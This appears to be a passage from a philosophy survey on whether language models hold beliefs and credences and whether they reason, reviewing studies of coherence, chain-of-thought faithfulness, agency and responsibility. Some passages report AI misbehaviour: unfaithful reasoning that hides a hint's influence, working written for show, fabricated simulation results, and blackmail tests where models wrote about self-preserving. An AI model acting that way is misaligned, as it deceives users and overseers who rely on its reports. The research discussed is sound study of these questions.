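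Suppose that many authors in a language model's training text repeat the myth that Napoleon was unusually short. A state that represents him as short helps the model predict what they write next. This state would be defective as a belief, but it does what the training requires. Like a toaster, such a model is arational, meaning that it is neither rational nor irrational.

The argument also explains why we shouldn't expect such a model to be consistent. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model that captures it well may contradict itself too. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

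Most models that people use have had further training, which Hofweber and colleagues think can turn the models' states into beliefs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust the model. If the raters reward truthful answers, the training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, so truth becomes one of the standards for those states. Connecting a model to a camera could have the same effect if the model's states respond to what the camera shows, and so could training on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

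### Does training settle what a state is for?

Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they represented the world accurately. If the only standard of correctness for a state were the goal of the process that shaped it, truth wouldn't be the standard for human beliefs either.

Millikan's account of function suggests where the argument goes wrong. Natural selection favoured the frog's signal only because it helped frogs survive, but it helped them by matching the presence of food, so the signal is false when there is no food. Similarly, a state in a language model might have improved the model's predictions because it matched the facts. Matching the facts could then be its function, even though the developers wanted only good predictions. The states in Othello-GPT seem to have helped predict moves in this way, by matching the board.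 The state that represents Napoleon as short is different, because it helped by matching what people write.

Hofweber and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that a true picture of the world is only a means to predicting text, and that a false one would be just as good if it predicted the text better. That is correct, but the same holds for frogs, since a false signal would have served them just as well if it had fed them better. So premise 3 may be true and the conclusion still too strong. Even a model trained only on text might have some states with truth as their standard, though probably not on every subject.

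Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they infer that language models can do nothing but predict words from the fact that initial training rewarded nothing else. Hofweber and colleagues don't make this mistake about abilities, since they allow that a model might build a detailed picture of the world. But they similarly infer all of a state's standards from the goal of training.

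Some philosophers who explain a state's content by its function also think later training is important. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that human feedback can give a model's states the function of representing the world, because raters reward factual accuracy. On this view, a model doesn't need a camera to represent the world, and having one wouldn't be enough. That seems right, since a camera might only give a model more data to predict if its training never rewarded accuracy.

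Human feedback may not aim at truth either. If the raters also think Napoleon was short, they will reward the model for saying so. Hofweber and colleagues concede that feedback connects a model to what raters believe, and that a camera may connect it only to how things appear. This worry is not very damaging, because children have beliefs even though they learn much of what they believe from adults who are sometimes wrong.

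A more serious problem is that premise 2 makes belief depend on history. Suppose a disk error produced an exact copy of a model that had been trained to be truthful. The copy would give the same answers, and those answers would have the same present causes, but its states would not have gained a function through training. People who thought that Swampman could reason the moment he left the swamp will want to say that the copy has beliefs if the original does.

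### A measure of credence

If a language model has beliefs, we can ask how strong they are. Language models assign probabilities only to the next token in a text, whereas a credence, or degree of belief, applies to what a whole sentence expresses.

Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model a question. Let p be the statement that it will rain on Saturday. We could ask "Is it the case that p?" and take the probability that the model answers "yes" as its credence. But this would usually be too low, because the model might also answer "indeed", or decline to answer. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, do the same for all the ways of dissenting, and ignore everything else:

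credence in p = probability of assenting / (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting).

Suppose a model has a probability of 0.54 of assenting to p and 0.18 of dissenting. The remaining 0.28 goes to other replies. Its credence in rain is then

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75.

Asked whether it will not rain, the same model has a probability of 0.28 of assenting and 0.42 of dissenting, so its credence in no rain is

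0.28 / (0.28 + 0.42) = 0.40.

The two credences add up to 1.15, but the rules of probability require them to add up to 1. Someone who bet on these credences would pay 75p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. She would spend £1.15 and get back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

A language model has no money to lose, so Hofweber and colleagues rely on a different argument, which the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. If the aim is truth, a credence should be close to 1 when the statement is true and close to 0 when it is false. We can measure the total error by squaring each credence's distance from that ideal and adding the results. If it rains, the model's error is 0.25² + 0.40² = 0.2225. Now compare it with a model whose credences are each lower by 0.075:

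| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.2225 | 0.9225 |
| 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.21125 | 0.91125 |

The coherent credences in the second row are more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every case, whereas no alternative to a coherent set is more accurate in every case. This gives a model a reason to be coherent if it aims at truth, but not if it aims only to match its training text.

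The measure has limits, some of which its inventors admit. It records what a model would answer, so it will be wrong about any model that has learned to lie. It also ignores confidence that a model states in words. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can express 80% confidence that *Cowboy Carter* is Beyoncé's latest album in two ways. It can give that answer a probability of 80%, or it can be certain to write that it is 80% sure. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street object more generally that there is no reliable way to infer a credence in what a string of words means from the probability of the string. The formula doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that a model's readiness to say "yes" reflects how strongly it believes something.

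### How coherent are the models?

If a model contradicts itself, it may be falling short of a standard of rationality, or it may be accurately reproducing contradictions in its training text. To tell which, researchers need to know how consistent that text was. Hase and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch on text about a partly invented world in which, for example, a person's place of education made certain occupations more likely. They compared the model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner that had the same evidence.

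The researchers then edited single facts in the model. In one case they changed where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the invented world, this made politician her most likely occupation, but the edited model still favoured "Hollywood producer". When one change should have led to another in this way, the model gave the edited fact correctly every time but the right consequence only 1% of the time. It also broke the rules for "not", "and" and "or" both before and after the edits.

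This was a poor result even for 2024, but the model was tiny, with 83 million parameters. It is also doubtful whether the edits tested the model's rationality at all. Hofweber and colleagues note that an edit changes a model from outside, rather than through the model's own response to evidence. If a surgeon implanted a belief in someone's brain, we wouldn't blame the patient for not having worked out its consequences by the time she woke up, though we would expect her to notice a conflict with her other beliefs eventually.

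Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested a larger model, the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They gave it 160 short texts, each of which fitted exactly one of three labels, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. To measure the model's credences, they took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer and rescaled them to add up to 1, which is in effect a simple version of the measure above. The sum of the credences in a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.293. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" for both questions. For example, its average credence was 0.11 that one sentence followed from another, and only 0.42 that it didn't.

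When Li and colleagues instead asked the model to write down its probabilities, the average error fell to 0.122, and the pairs tended to add up to slightly more than 1 rather than much less. If the model has credences, at least one of these methods measures them badly. They had also prevented the model from working through a problem before answering. They cite a separate comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1, so not all language models are incoherent in this way.

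Coherence also depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 90% or at least 95% on a review site. The second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke rules like this in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30.

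Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of probabilities to apply them to. A person with settled beliefs gives roughly the same answers on different days without looking at her notes. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) therefore treats a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than as one coherent view.

### Changing one's mind during a conversation

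Rational believers also revise their beliefs when they get new evidence. Hofweber and colleagues think this standard doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. But people often give models new information during conversations, and their answers change in response. Goldstein and Levinstein use this to answer an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights don't change while someone uses it, but its internal activations do.

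Filbry and colleagues tested how well models revise their probabilities. In one task, a model had to identify an invented type of protein from experimental results and was given all the probabilities it needed. Models did badly when they had to answer at once, but recent models came very close to the correct answer when they could work through the problem first. A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but sometimes made up the results when it couldn't run one. Once it could run code, it approximated the answer well.

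The protein task shows that models can do the calculation, but it doesn't show that they believe the result. A student can correctly calculate the probability of a disease in an exam question without believing that anyone is ill. The other task, a game of twenty questions about animals, is closer to belief revision. It compared a model's final probabilities with those implied by its own judgments about each answer. When given time to reason, Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent over ten questions.

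A better sign of belief is whether a model's stated probabilities match what it does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model puts the probability at 30% for each of 100 patients and recommends treating half of them. If 30% reflects all the information the model has about each patient, those it treats should be no more likely to be ill than the others. If they are more likely to be ill, its decisions draw on information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies, but they were small for the strongest models. This is some evidence that a model's stated probabilities are connected to the rest of its behavior.

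### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Most theories of belief also require beliefs to be connected to desires. For example, believing that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. So although Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, they think it is still an open question whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

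Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as Millière and Buckner describe their view, are more confident that language models have beliefs. They start from the fact that models answer questions. They argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so anyone who accepts that models do so should accept that models have beliefs and intentions. A sceptic will say that models only produce text that we can use as answers, as a calculator does with sums. Such critics allow at most that talk of a model's beliefs is a useful fiction. The dispute over whether models really answer questions is therefore almost the same as the dispute over whether they have beliefs.

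Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for whether an internal state of a model is a belief. The state should generally track the truth, fit with the model's other such states, be detectable in the same way across different subjects, and guide what the model produces. Existing methods haven't found states that meet all four. In one study, Levinstein and Herrmann checked probes that seemed to detect whether a model treated a sentence as true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same sentences, so they had probably detected something that only correlates with truth. This failure of the probes doesn't show that the models lack beliefs.

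The best evidence of desires and intentions comes from models that act as agents. A coding agent breaks a task into steps, writes code, runs tests and tries something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent wants the test to pass and believes the error is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein raise three doubts: the agent's goal comes from its user, it begins each session without memories of earlier ones, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and instructions rather than a unified set of goals.

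The first two doubts are weak. An employee's intention to finish a report is her own even if her manager assigned it, and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs and desires. The third is more serious. Butlin thinks many agents built from language models may meet his standard for agency, but that most don't have desires. In his view, desires also require a coherent set of goals that the system learned and uses in practical reasoning.

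Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's answer, which makes it hard to say what the model believes or wants. The first of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation involves a different agent, so the agent playing chess in one conversation wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote in another. The results of Filbry and colleagues fit this well, since the models were much more coherent within a conversation than across conversations. But most of these agents would exist for only a few minutes, and it would be misleading to ask what the model itself believes.

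The other reply is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing its user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. Its beliefs could then be stable even though its answers aren't. The measure of credence that Hofweber and colleagues propose would fail for such a model, because it relies on the model's answers reflecting its beliefs.

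## Whether language models reason

AI systems have now proved major open theorems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Philosophers who deny that these systems reason therefore now argue from how the systems produce their output rather than from its poor quality.

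### An argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue as follows:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

Both premises can be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. A detective might say that if the butler is guilty, he was in the library at nine, because the murder happened there. She might add that if he is guilty, he was not in the library at nine, because a reliable witness saw him in the garden. Together, her two statements imply that the butler is innocent.

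Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that the premises entail the conclusions or make them more likely. As Gottlieb and colleagues explain, the second premise depends on what a model's evidence is about. Suppose a model outputs the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". Its training gave it evidence that "Paris" often follows the words "the capital of France is". This is evidence about English text, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about a city. Someone would make the same mistake if she concluded that fire-breathing animals exist because "dragon" often appears near "fire". Stoljar and Zhang allow that the model's conclusions might also be about words. Its inferences could then be correct, but it would be thinking only about text.

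I don't find this convincing. A historian's evidence about Napoleon consists mostly of words, but she can still draw correct conclusions about him if she has reason to trust her sources. Learning from text also doesn't imply that a model's premises are about text. A person forms beliefs about trees from patterns of light that reach her eyes. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it developed internal states that tracked the board, which suggests that a language model can do something similar. And when a user asks a model to solve a logic puzzle, the relevant evidence is in the puzzle, whatever the model learned in training.

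Stoljar and Zhang support the first premise by imagining a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support its conclusions. They say we should conclude that it isn't a thinker at all. They intend the premise to hold only for the most part, so it allows for the many mistakes psychologists have found in human reasoning.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that irrationality would prove that models think:

1. An agent that is being irrational is making incorrect inferences.
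2. An incorrect inference is an inference.
3. Anyone who makes inferences is thinking.
4. So an agent that is being irrational is thinking.

An incorrect inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who finds one in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference, and all three accounts of inference discussed earlier allow for bad ones. So if models really did draw conclusions about cities from facts about words, they would still be thinking, though badly.

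This is a good reply to anyone who says that models are irrational, but it doesn't by itself refute the first premise. We can tell that the pupil made a bad inference partly because she gets other problems right. Davidson would say that if she never got anything right, we would have no grounds for ascribing premises and conclusions to her. Stoljar and Zhang can likewise say that a system that never inferred correctly would not be inferring at all.

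Gottlieb and colleagues have another objection to the first premise. A system might think and still be arational if all its thinking were association. They suspect that language models are like this, if they think at all.

### Four ways to change a model

Their test is whether reasons can change a transition, or whether only extinction and counterconditioning can. The same test distinguished the diner's nausea at the smell of lutefisk from an inference. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world, then consider the ways people change what models do.

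Training a model further on text can produce what looks like extinction. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model that has learned only from the nonsense sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so it always follows "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely appear together, it will gradually stop doing so. Developers can also train a model on people's ratings. A model that has picked up the phrase "that's a stupid question" from internet forums will stop using it if raters keep giving it low scores. Gottlieb and colleagues count this as counterconditioning because the scores attach a negative value to the response.

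Users can also change a setting such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to putting electrodes in someone's brain that make her think of food whenever she tries to do arithmetic. The electrodes would disrupt her arithmetic whether she had been using inference or association, so the effect of this kind of change isn't evidence of either.

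Gottlieb and colleagues' classification of training is questionable. A pupil may learn long division from a teacher who only marks her answers right or wrong, and still end up with a procedure that works for new numbers. How someone acquired a transition doesn't determine what kind it is. They could answer that the teacher can also explain a mistake to the pupil, who will change her method in response. Their argument therefore depends mainly on talking to the model, the remaining way of changing its behaviour.

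### Reasons given in conversation

Suppose a user tells a model that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4. The model answers 9, apparently because it has found the rule y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like real learning and not much like association. But they deny that the model is responding to reasons:

1. A consideration rationally changes a thinker's mind only if it becomes her reason for the change.
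2. It can become her reason only if she believes it.
3. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.
4. Conversation doesn't change the weights.
5. So nothing a user says can rationally change a model's mind.

If a user points out that Baltimore isn't in Texas, a model may stop calling it the capital of Texas. On this view, the model still hasn't come to believe what the user said.

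Premise 3 is the weakest. At the start of their paper, Gottlieb and colleagues count both standing beliefs and passing judgments as thoughts. A standing belief may require a lasting change in the model's weights, but a passing judgment may need only a change in its internal activity. If a patient with severe amnesia hears from a nurse that the lift is broken and takes the stairs, the broken lift is his reason, even if he forgets about it five minutes later.

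Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a less demanding proposal, that a user's words rationally change a model by directing its attention. They reply with the philosopher Susanna Siegel's view that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it. To apply this test, we would first have to know whether models infer. That may be true, but it weakens their own argument, because if we can't tell whether conversation gives a model reasons, we can't say that only extinction and counterconditioning change what it does.

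The example of the red bananas is a more direct test. Suppose a user describes a planet where ripe bananas are red, and the model then describes a fruit bowl there with red bananas in it. One sentence has stopped the model from associating "banana" with "yellow", without repeated examples or low scores. This may still be association, if the model has only learned to add strange details after descriptions of strange worlds. That is possible in any single case, but the ability looks less like the link between "salt" and "pepper" as it extends to more new subjects.

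### Learning to work through problems

Many recent models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them to do this well by giving them problems whose answers a computer can check, letting them write at length, and rewarding correct final answers. This makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely.

Gottlieb and colleagues discuss human ratings rather than this method, but they would presumably call it counterconditioning too. But the developers reward a whole solution, not a particular step from one thought to another, and the model must then solve problems it has never seen. Learning that "furiously" follows "sleep" would not help it solve them. The training seems to strengthen general ways of working, such as trying a simple case first or checking a result.

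Whether a model checks its own work is especially important for their test. Suppose a model writes that a ticket costs £7, then writes that the question said £3, and starts the sum again. It has dropped a conclusion because something it read removed the support for it, without any change to its weights. We would expect a thinker to respond to a reason in this way, provided that the correction really affects what the model does next.

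Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, think the working a language model shows only looks like reasoning. A woman who comes home to a wet lawn may guess that it rained, and then check whether the street is wet too. In their view, a model produces a plausible guess, because similar explanations appear in its training text, but doesn't check it against the world. When a user asks it to think step by step, it imitates the way people set out their reasoning.

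The point about testing doesn't apply to a coding agent that tests whether a line is causing an error by changing it and running the program again. Floridi and colleagues would say that this agent relies on an outside tool, but the woman also relies on something outside herself when she looks at the street. Their claim about imitation is easier to investigate, because if a model's written steps only imitate reasoning, changing them shouldn't affect its answer.

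### Changing the written steps

Good written reasoning followed by a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a model could reach the answer some other way and write a consistent justification for it. The written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical case, in which someone adds a misleading hint to a question. The model changes its answer to match the hint, but its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

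Researchers therefore alter the reasoning itself. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' reasoning, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and found that the effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, showed that much of this variation depends on how hard the task is for the model. They altered one step of a model's solution, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. When they changed a number or an operation, Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on easy maths problems and 64.5% on hard arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the figures were about 12% and 78%.

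Neither response rules out reasoning. A student who can do a sum in her head will ignore a misprint in the worked solution, and one who relies on the solution may carry the misprint through to the end. But a good reasoner should also catch some mistakes. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length, carried errors through in only 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the set of questions. Jia and Mu suggest that it was better at checking itself, but it is hard to tell whether a model has corrected a mistake or ignored it. When they used another AI model to classify the cases in which Gemma still got the right answer, it classified between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as ignoring the mistake, depending on how they worded its instructions.

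Jia and Mu tested only problems that the models had originally solved, which can distort the results. Suppose a model solves 80 out of 100 problems. When we alter a step in its reasoning, it changes its answer appropriately on 60 of those 80, but on only 5 of the other 20. If we count only the solved problems, the model seems to follow its written reasoning 60/80 = 75% of the time, but the true figure is 65/100 = 65%. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, found a gap of 7.4 percentage points when they tested GLM-5.3 on arithmetic. A bias of that size could not explain a rise from 3.9% to 64.5%.

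Pan and Pan's method is also a better test of inference. They used a program to compute the correct answer to each altered problem, so they could check whether the model's new answer was correct. A model that associated each number with various answers might also change its answer when a number changed, but the new answer would rarely be correct.

### Working done for show

Larger models also write steps that they don't seem to need. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity. They compared the probes with another language model that could read only the steps written so far. On questions that mainly required recall, the probes could usually predict the answer from the start, long before the other model could find it in the text. On difficult science questions, both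 the probes and the other model began near chance and improved as more steps were written.

The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the two kinds of prediction improved, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its working may have been for show even on hard questions. But when a model went back on an earlier step or announced a sudden insight, the probes nearly always registered a large internal change at some point in the same response. This suggests that a model that writes "wait" is often genuinely uncertain, although the internal change didn't consistently happen at the same point as the change in the text.

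Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step matters. They slightly altered the numbers in one step and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too, then averaged the two changes:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

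The second measurement is necessary because a step that confirms a correct result may make no difference unless an earlier step is wrong. Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are not. The step's score is ½ × (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20. On a set of maths problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, scored 0.005 or less. Another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

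The steps in a model's reasoning that most affect its answer are often the ones we would expect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured a sentence's influence by running a model 100 times from that sentence and comparing the answers with those it gave after a sentence with a different meaning. The most influential sentences tended to be those in which the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step.

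Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, warn that editing a model's reasoning by hand can have small and unstable effects, and recommend having the model rewrite the passage many times instead. They used this method to study tests in which models resort to blackmail. The models sometimes wrote about preserving themselves, but these sentences had little effect on whether the models blackmailed anyone. So we can't tell from a list of the considerations in a model's reasoning which of them affected its decision, just as we couldn't tell from a list of reasons for taking an umbrella why the woman took hers.

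People also misdescribe their reasons. The customers in the wine shop didn't realise that the music had influenced them, but that doesn't show that they never reason. Similarly, a model may still reason even if some of its written working played no part in producing its answer. It may have reached the answer by an inference that it didn't write down.

The experiments refute the claim that written steps are always mere imitation, since altering them can change the answer to a hard problem. They don't show whether the steps are inferences, because in a chain of associations each thought also causes the next. I think long proofs are better evidence. If a process got each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A system that completes such proofs must either be far more accurate than that or be good at finding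 and repairing its mistakes. Someone could still call the process association, as Buckner calls inference a refined form of association, but that would no longer imply that the process was arational.

### Failing easy questions

The same systems still make mistakes that few people would make. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people should find easy, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four similar tasks, and the five best averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, both on repeated tries and across a group.

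A drop of about this size doesn't necessarily indicate a deeper weakness. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each group from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the questions aren't a representative sample of easy ones. Given several tries, the five best models succeeded at least once on every group, so they seem to have the necessary abilities but don't use them reliably.

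Many of the failures also have little to do with reasoning, and a person who reasons well but sees poorly might make them too. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on visual problems than on text problems. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, while GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, scored 10.6%.

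It is more worrying if a model's answer depends on the wording of the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording the questions in a well-known test lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. The researchers conclude that the models owed part of their success to familiarity with the original wording. This seems fair, since someone who understands why an answer is right should recognise the same question in other words. But familiar wording can't explain why the models still answered many of the reworded questions correctly.

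People also reason unevenly, as Wason's card task showed, and some of their mistakes resemble a model's. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) describes a question that defined X as a man and Y as a woman, so that "XYxx" stood for a family with two boys. Some people and some models ignored the definition and interpreted the symbols as "transgender", apparently because of a familiar association.

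So a model that fails an easy question may still have reasoned when it solved a hard one, but the failure shows that whatever produced the success doesn't work everywhere we would expect. Someone who thinks the model has a general rule can say, with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, that something interfered with it. But this reply could explain away every failure unless there is independent evidence of the interference, which the starling experiments provided by varying how much the birds had eaten. Poor vision could plausibly explain the mistake about the neon sign, but not a wrong answer to a reworded question about law.

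## What depends on the difference

A language model can solve a hard problem and then fail a reworded version of an easy one, so people who rely on such systems need to know when past success is a good guide to future success. They also need to know whom to blame when something goes wrong, and whether they owe the system anything. These three questions don't all depend on the same kind of rationality.

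### Predicting what a system will do next

Suppose a hospital has two robots that carry blood samples from a ward to the laboratory. The first has a map and plans a route to wherever the laboratory is. The second learned by copying recordings of porters, who always turned left at the lift. The robots behave identically until the laboratory moves to the right of the lift. The hospital tells both robots about the move, but only the first turns right. The second still turns left and delivers the samples to an empty room.

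Someone who knows which robot she has can predict whether the samples will arrive after the move. If she thinks each robot is equally likely, she can only give the samples a 50% chance of arriving. A thousand successful deliveries before the move wouldn't help her, because both robots would have made them. She would learn more from one trip with the usual corridor blocked.

Animals differ in a similar way. Like Adams's rats, the mice in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* adjusted to a change in the food's value only if pressing the lever had not become a habit. An experimenter who knows how a mouse learned to press can therefore predict whether it will keep pressing when the food loses its value.

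The forecaster needs only the causal part of intrinsic rationality, which is that a goal and a picture of the world guide what the system does. For forecasting, it doesn't matter whether the first robot's map has a meaning of its own, or whether the robot experiences anything, since a zombie with the same map would also turn right.

Even that may not be enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that always picks the treatment it expects to work best. It has learned exactly how two treatments, here called A and B, affect ordinary patients. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen:

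| | Ordinary patients: A works | Ordinary patients: B works | With the drug: A works | With the drug: B works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI gives ordinary patients B with either model. It gives patients on the drug B if it has the first model and A if it has the second. Nobody could tell which model it has by watching it treat ordinary patients, however many there were. Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the AI learns that conditions have changed but not how, an observer who knows only its past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Knowing something about the structure of its inner model narrows the range of possible decisions.

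Behaviour does reveal more about the inside as it gets more varied. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned to predict its surroundings. Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues, since this indicates which it is more likely to achieve. From many such choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action will have a certain result, with an error of at most

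√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps the agent can handle and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.25 for an agent that can handle 11 steps, and about 0.08 for one that can handle 101. For an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action, the method reveals nothing.

So the copying robot could match the planner at every errand only if it had somehow learned the layout of the hospital. But the proof shows only that an observer could extract this information from the agent's choices, not that the agent consults it. A vast table listing the right move for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem gives people who think Block's machine lacks intelligence no reason to change their minds.

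Real systems can resemble both robots at once. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a goal square. It did about as well when they rotated or reflected the mazes, so it wasn't just relying on familiar layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

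Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often pursuing its goal with a faulty map. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Simple changes to the internal activity also didn't reliably change what the model did. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and internal tests for goals. Despite that doubt, a forecaster can still use the probes if they improve her forecasts.

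### Who is to blame

If a model that answers a bank's letters tells a widow falsely that her claim is invalid, she can complain to the bank. Whether she could also blame the model is a different matter. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that she could not:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
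3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their actions as their own.
5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

A man who deliberately deceives a friend has committed himself to a course of action, and she can ask him to answer for it, but she can't if he hurts her during an epileptic seizure. Keshet uses promises to support the second premise. Someone who promises to help you understands that she has taken on an obligation and can later recognise that she failed to meet it, whereas a thermometer that gives the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned.

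The fourth premise relies on how language models generate text. They calculate a probability for each possible next token and usually pick one at random in proportion to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, since tossing a coin doesn't make anyone the author of a decision. But the computation before the random step could still amount to weighing reasons. He replies that even models that write out their working only select text statistically. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out reasoning, just as a person's decision can consist of neurons firing and still be a decision. His premise therefore depends on Searle's view that a program's states have no meaning of their own.

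Keshet also says that a model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. That is something people can test. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a general way of doing so, based on what he calls meta-reflection. This is the ability to keep doing as well as one's limits allow when those limits change. A tester would proceed roughly as follows:

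1. Choose a goal, such as avoiding animal products.
2. Change something that makes the goal harder or easier to achieve, such as how hungry the person is.
3. See whether she switches to the best strategy still open to her.
4. Note the conditions under which she fails.

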